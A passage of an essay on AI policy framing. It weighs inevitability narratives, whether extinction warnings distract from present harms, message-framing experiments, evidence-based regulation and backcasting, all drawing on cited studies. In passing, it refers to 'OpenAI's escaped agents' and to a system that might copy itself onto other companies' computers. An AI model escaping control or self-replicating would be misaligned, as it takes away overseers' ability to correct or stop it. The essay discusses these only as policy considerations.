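The caseworker also needs reasons. A screen that shows only "risk score: 87" gives her nothing to check, whereas "two employers reported wages in March" lets her discover that the tenant changed jobs that month. She needs real authority to reject a recommendation, too. If approving takes one click but rejecting takes a page of explanation and counts against her targets, she will learn to approve. The agency could mix in cases whose correct answers it already knows, to find out how many mistakes she catches. It could then use the results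 to change the screen or the workload as well as to retrain her.

Some errors would still be invisible to a human overseer. In 2016 the state of Arkansas began using an algorithm to set the hours of home care that disabled people received. Nurses still visited them and filled in the assessment but could no longer change the result, and many people lost hours of care they depended on. Kevin De Liban, a legal aid lawyer, sued the state on behalf of some of them. The litigation revealed mistakes in how the software handled certain conditions, including cerebral palsy. No nurse could have found these mistakes from a single visit. In *Rethinking the Loop*, Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025) call for human oversight that encircles the AI used in public benefits.

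For the housing agency, that would mean someone who compares outcomes across all its caseworkers and can suspend the system. Tenants would receive an explanation they could challenge, and would keep their benefit until an appeal was decided.

Even then, the caseworker would have no say in whether the agency used the system. Green's own proposal addresses that decision. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that its planned form of human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could adopt the system only with democratic approval.

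## Which framing serves policy better

Citizens are unlikely to use the power that Green would give them if they think AI is coming whatever they say, or that somebody already has it under control. How leaders, campaigners and scholars describe AI's future may therefore affect what governments do about it. Most arguments about this depend on predicting how audiences will react, and researchers have tested only some of those predictions.

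### Inevitability and democratic choice

Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat (2025) argue in *Creating certainty where there is none* that confident talk about AI's future leaves citizens with less to decide. They closely read 31 texts, mostly from the year after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Thirteen were by enthusiasts such as Andreessen and ten were by "catastrophists" such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI. Five were by critics of both camps, such as Gebru, and three presented several views.

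Many of the texts speak of what AI will do for or to "humanity". Garibay-Petersen and colleagues object that AI affects people very differently. A worker in a poor country who labels training data for low pay does not have the same prospects as a shareholder in a rich one. Such workers find it harder to organise when all people are said to be in the same position.

The texts also tend to describe AI as an agent, which leaves people only to react to it. Garibay-Petersen and colleagues quote the political theorist Lucia Rafanelli, who imagines a sexist AI system rejecting a woman's job application. Rafanelli points out that the woman is subject to the power of the people who wrote the code and those who chose to use it.

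Their main argument about democracy is that voters have nothing to choose between if only one future is possible, and parliaments seem too slow if that future is also arriving fast. Power then passes to whoever looks best able to handle an emergency. When the AI industry raises the alarm, the obvious candidates are the AI companies themselves.

This is good evidence that influential writers give citizens little role, but it doesn't show that citizens lost any choices as a result. To show that, researchers would need to find, for example, legislators who dropped a proposal because they thought AI was unstoppable. Some of the texts also fit the argument badly. Garibay-Petersen and colleagues quote Yudkowsky's "If we go ahead on this everyone will die", but that is a conditional warning meant to persuade people to stop. They also find that critics such as Gebru call for immediate action, so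 urgency alone does not show that a writer wants to exclude the public.

The technical part of their case is weaker now. They thought the short timelines for AGI had little scientific basis, because the models of 2023 and 2024 struggled with arithmetic and with problems unlike those in their training data. If AI is improving as fast as METR's 2026 results suggest, the urgency is at least partly justified. The worry about democracy would then be more serious, because parliaments would have less time.

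Citizens can make up for a lack of time in an emergency by deliberating beforehand. Garibay-Petersen and colleagues quote the literary scholar Elaine Scarry on the common presumption that people in an emergency can think or act but not both, and her book *Thinking in an Emergency* rejects it. People learn to resuscitate strangers in classes, before any emergency, and Switzerland planned its fallout shelters in peacetime. A parliament could similarly decide now who may halt an AI project and on what evidence. Even MIRI, whose warnings are among the most urgent, asks governments to do this as part of its "off switch".

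The usual reply to critics of inevitability talk is that some of the pressure is real, and that reformers with what Dafoe calls a naive model of what is possible will waste their effort. Suppose a port city bans automated cranes to protect dockers' jobs, and the shipping companies move to the next port. The council would have done better to seek an agreement with neighbouring ports first. But competition would not have settled everything. Even with the cranes allowed, the council could have decided how much of the savings went to the dockers, and the port's owners would have been responsible for any accidents.

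Realism is therefore a reason to choose carefully where to act. Claiming that AI is inevitable discourages people from looking for places where they could act, and a government that repeats this claim while spending heavily may help bring about lock-in.

### Whether warnings distract from present harms

Gebru and others say that warnings about AI escaping human control draw attention away from the harm AI already does, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim on 10,800 people in three online experiments in 2024. The first involved 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

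Hoes and Gilardi divided the participants into four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to human existence. Another read about immediate harms, a third about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in topic but not in style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. Not every experiment included all three ratings.

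The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If the headlines also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows how they changed. The adjusted p-value indicates how easily chance could produce a difference that large, after a correction for the number of tests. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

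| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Effect of existential headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

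Only one result fits the distraction argument. In the second experiment, people who had read the existential headlines thought immediate harms would have less impact, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The larger third experiment did not reproduce it. The article's title is slightly stronger than these mixed results support, but Hoes and Gilardi are right that they found no consistent sign of distraction. In the third experiment, all four groups considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

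The experiments have two important limits. Participants read five headlines once and answered straight away, whereas the public has heard such warnings for years. Participants could also give both kinds of risk high ratings, while a parliamentary committee with limited time has to choose between them.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a later review, raises the second problem. It accepts that the experiments count against a simple version of the argument about individuals, but says they do not settle what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI have made documented harms less visible. The dispute has therefore moved from public opinion to institutions, where nobody has run a comparable test.

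*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) breaks the institutional version into four causal claims: warnings increase hype and investment, let technology executives dominate policy debates, help companies turn public discussion towards the future, and lead politicians to legislate for future AI instead of present AI. Investment in generative AI did grow nearly eightfold after 2022, to 25.2 billion dollars, but ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation than the warnings, many of which it probably also caused. Even if the warnings did attract money, some of it could pay for work on present harms.

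Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter, so he has an interest in the answer. The point about causes is still sound, but a lack of evidence that warnings distract institutions doesn't show that they don't. Researchers could test this by counting the hearings, research grants and regulators' staff devoted to each kind of risk before and after the extinction statement of May 2023.

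Such a count would need careful interpretation. The EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems, which cover many present harms. Someone who accepts the distraction argument could cite this as evidence, but the Commission's reasons were that technical standards were not ready and businesses found the rules burdensome.

Warnings of extinction may also fail to make people act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work mostly for campaign and policy organisations, tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Existential risk was the weakest theme for mobilising them. People became more concerned about AI when messages dealt with jobs, relationships or mental health. If that result holds up, campaigners who fear extinction have a practical reason to talk about present harms as well.

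### Emphasising human choice

The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) advises campaigners to stress human involvement at every stage of AI by explaining that people choose the data, clean it, test the system and decide what to do with the results. The institute, an American non-profit that studies how to communicate about social problems, recommends this because it found that Americans often see AI as something that works by itself and in opposition to people. When AI does harm, they tend to blame a few people who misuse it, so they underestimate the need to regulate the industry.

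The FrameWorks Institute tested messages on 7,867 American adults between July 2022 and March 2023, according to its *Methods Supplement Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026). Participants spent at least 30 seconds on a short message before answering questions, while a control group answered the questions without seeing a message. The questions covered participants' beliefs about AI, their support for various policies, and whether they thought the government, companies or society could reduce bias in AI. One of the policies was a US Department of Artificial Intelligence, which Sanders and Casar later included in their bill.

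Explaining human involvement made people less likely to believe that AI can function without humans. In focus groups and interviews, the FrameWorks Institute also told people that AI is not aware or conscious in the way humans are. Participants who had described AI as an outside force taking over society began to describe it as a technology that humans can control. The institute's *Framing Social Implications of AI Toolkit V2* (2026) therefore recommends distinguishing AI from human thinking, because this "reduces fatalism and fear".

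These results give some support to the view that talking about human choice empowers people. But someone who learns that AI depends on people may not want a law about it. The messages were also mostly about biased data, and FrameWorks tested them before AI agents were widely used.

Critics of this approach worry that it makes people complacent, and the same focus groups provide some evidence for this. FrameWorks counts it as a success that people who feared an AI takeover were "seemingly reassured" to hear that AI has no consciousness. But it was a success only if the reassurance was justified. OpenAI's escaped agents show that people can lose control of a system that is not conscious, even one they designed. Rules that require human oversight can give the same false reassurance.

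FrameWorks itself warns that describing AI as merely processing data can lead to another kind of complacency, because people may conclude that it is objective and makes no mistakes. The institute therefore advises campaigners to explain bias as well. Campaigners could likewise say that people decide which AI systems to build but cannot yet reliably control all of them.

### How people respond to what they think is certain

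No one seems to have published an experiment on whether believing that AI is inevitable changes people's support for regulating it. Researchers could run a simple one by telling one group that advanced AI will arrive whatever anyone decides and another that its arrival depends on political choices. Both groups would read the same forecast of what AI could do, so that any difference in their support for regulation came from the claim of inevitability.

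In one of the closest studies, Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang varied the timing of AI's effects rather than their inevitability, giving people forecasts in which AI transformed society as early as 2026 or as late as 2060. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that those who read the earlier dates were slightly more anxious about losing their jobs, but their support for government measures such as retraining barely changed. This suggests that urgency affects opinion less than Garibay-Petersen and colleagues fear. It is weak evidence about inevitability, because a person can consider AI in 2060 just as certain as AI next year.

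Armin Granulo, Andreas Raff and Christoph Fuchs found that people who see AI as a replacement for workers are less satisfied with democracy and less inclined to take part in politics. In AlphaGalileo's *Perceiving AI as a ‘job killer’ negatively influences attitudes toward democracy*, Granulo suggests telling people that AI's future "is not predetermined, but can be shaped through democratic choices". This suggestion is reasonable, but it still needs the kind of direct test described above.

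Psychologists have better evidence on how people respond to outcomes they think are certain, though it does not concern AI. Before the 2000 American presidential election, Aaron Kay, Maria Jimenez and John Jost gave people different estimates of whether George W. Bush or Al Gore would win. Both Democrats and Republicans found a candidate more desirable when they thought he was more likely to win, but people without a party loyalty did not. Kristin Laurin later found that San Franciscans were quicker to justify a ban on plastic water bottles in the days after it took effect than in the days before.

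An experiment that Laurin, Kay and Gráinne Fitzsimons published in 2012 is the most relevant to AI. They told some people that the government would definitely lower speed limits, and others that it would very probably do so but might not. Compared with people who heard nothing about a decision, the first group liked the idea more and the second liked it less. People seem to accept a restriction when they cannot avoid it but resist it when they might still prevent it.

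If people react to AI in the same way, inevitability claims would encourage them to accept it, while conditional warnings would encourage them to oppose it. That would support Garibay-Petersen and colleagues' complaint about false certainty, and would be a reason not to criticise MIRI and Mechanize as if they were doing the same thing.

But a speed limit is a single rule that a government can impose on a known date. AI reaches people gradually, through many products, and no company can guarantee that it will arrive. Many people may not believe an executive who calls it inevitable.

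### Following observed effects

Policymakers could also try to avoid these grand stories and judge AI by what it does. In *Competing narratives in AI ethics*, Watson, Mökander and Floridi (2024) defend a version of this approach, sociotechnical pragmatism. They contrast it with sociotechnical dogmatism, which holds that better technology will solve society's problems, and sociotechnical skepticism, which stresses AI's unacceptable risks. They admit that few people fully accept either view.

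Watson and colleagues think both views are incomplete. Dogmatists pay too little attention to the people whom progress harms. Skeptics blame technology for faults common to any large organisation, which makes it hard for them to say whether a flawed algorithm would be better or worse than the flawed officials it replaces. A pragmatist instead examines a particular system in a particular place. The people it affects have a say in how much error is tolerable and which goals matter most. Policymakers try changes to both the software and the institution, measure the results, and give people who are harmed a way to seek redress.

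One of their examples is a 2019 study by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues of an algorithm that helped American health systems choose patients for extra care. The algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost, as a substitute for how ill the patient was. Less money had been spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the algorithm underestimated how ill Black patients were. Correcting the problem would have nearly tripled the share of Black patients who got extra help. A dogmatist might have kept the algorithm because it predicted costs accurately, and a skeptic might have scrapped it. The researchers measured its effects and found a fault that its developer could fix.

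Pragmatism works well in cases like this because the harm was measurable and the developer could correct it. It is harder to apply to systems that do not exist yet. Watson and colleagues acknowledge that people who want to slow AI down because it may become too powerful do not fit neatly into their scheme. These people share the dogmatists' belief in technology's power and the skeptics' wish to restrain it.

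In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell agree that governments need evidence. But they argue that if governments demand strong proof before regulating anything, they will neglect risks that are hard to study in advance. Tobacco firms in the 1960s and fossil fuel firms in the 1980s took advantage of such demands by calling for more research to delay regulation. AI companies also hold much of the relevant evidence.

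The AI Act's main rules for high-risk systems will take effect more than six and a half years after the European Commission's draft. At the pace METR measured in 2026, the tasks that AI can complete would become about a hundred times longer in two years. A law that responded only to the observed effects of today's systems would soon apply to very different ones.

Casper and colleagues propose that governments begin with rules that produce evidence. They list 15 aims for such rules, including registering models, having outsiders assess their risks, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. A pragmatist could accept all of these. Watson and colleagues also want governments to make improvements even when information is incomplete, so the objection applies less to them than to officials who treat a lack of evidence as a reason to do nothing.

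Reporting rules are not enough for some risks. If MIRI is right that nobody would get a second try with a superintelligence, the crucial incident report would come too late. The standard of proof should depend on how bad a mistake would be and whether anyone could undo it. A city trying out software for scheduling bin collections can wait to see what goes wrong. A government has good reason to act on weaker evidence, at least with temporary measures, when a system might copy itself onto other companies' computers. It would still have to consider the harm those measures could do, since a pause might delay a useful medicine.

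### Widening the range of futures

Even if citizens are free to choose a future, they need more than one to choose from. For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 students in Budapest, half before ChatGPT came out and half after. None studied science or technology. Vicsek and Pinter asked them to imagine a very bad and a very good future with AI and robots, and separately asked what they expected to happen.

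The students described bad futures easily and in detail, often drawing on films such as *The Terminator* and *The Matrix*. Fifty of the 60 brought up science fiction without prompting. One said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." Their good futures were much vaguer and closer to the present, with smart homes and robots that washed the dishes. Vicsek and Pinter call this difference the *AI futures imagination gap*.

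Most of the students thought films exaggerated real problems, and they typically placed the worst outcomes 100 to 200 years away. Vicsek and Pinter suggest that people may even dismiss a real danger because it sounds like the plot of a film. Anyone who warns about a loss of control has to deal with that reaction.

Sixty students in one city cannot represent the public, and the interviews do not show that films caused the gap. People may find it easier to imagine disaster than happiness on any subject, and the study did not compare AI with another one, such as the future of medicine. Still, the students' difficulty in imagining a good future is a problem for policy, because voters who can imagine no greater benefit than a better dishwasher have little to ask of a government except protection.

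Vicsek and Pinter recommend *backcasting*, a method in which people agree on a future they want and then work backwards to the steps that would lead to it. Suppose a town's residents want old people in 2040 to be able to live at home for as long as they wish. AI systems would call for help after a fall and handle the paperwork, but a human would decide how much care each old person received. The group then asks what would have to be in place by 2035. One answer is that old people could switch off the monitoring without losing their care. By 2031, that would require contracts that prevent suppliers from insisting on monitoring, and enough carers to visit the people who refuse it. The town's first step might therefore be to train carers. A forecaster who started from the monitoring products already on sale would more likely ask how quickly old people would adopt them.

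Köves and colleagues (2025) ran a backcasting study with AI experts that produced the idea of "entangled AI", meaning AI closely connected with human well-being, nature and justice. This picture is richer than what most of the students had, but it is still very general, and it came from specialists. Vicsek and Pinter admit that such exercises rarely reach the wider public, and that a future that appeals to wealthy people in rich countries may not suit anyone else. They also mention the Future of Life Institute's contests for stories about a good world in 2045. The institute, which was also behind the pause letter, evidently thinks that people need hopeful futures as well as warnings.

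Adrian Smith and Andy Stirling, who study technology policy, want governments to widen the choice of technologies too. According to the University of Sussex's *Sussex academics challenge tech‑driven futures in a UNESCO think‑piece* (2026), they argue that power over technological choices shapes the future, and that determinism is convenient for those who hold that power. They make five proposals:

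- examine whose interests and power are behind a technology
- support a wider variety of technologies, based on different economic and political values
- draw attention to more of the possible social and ecological outcomes
- admit uncertainty and take precautions
- let more people take part in decisions about technology

If Canada applied these proposals to its target of 60 percent AI adoption by 2034, officials would publish which companies stood to gain from it. They would compare the target with other ways to spend the money, such as hiring more nurses or funding small AI systems that hospitals could run themselves. They would also say what evidence would lead them to lower the target, and Canadians would debate the figure itself as well as the safeguards.

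Because Smith and Stirling include precaution, their proposals fit Casper and colleagues' concerns better than a policy of waiting for observed effects would. The proposals are harder to apply where countries compete. A town can train carers without asking anyone's permission, but a country that wants to develop AI more slowly than its rivals may need their agreement. People who use backcasting can include an international agreement as one of the steps, then ask who would have to sign it and what each signatory would want in return.
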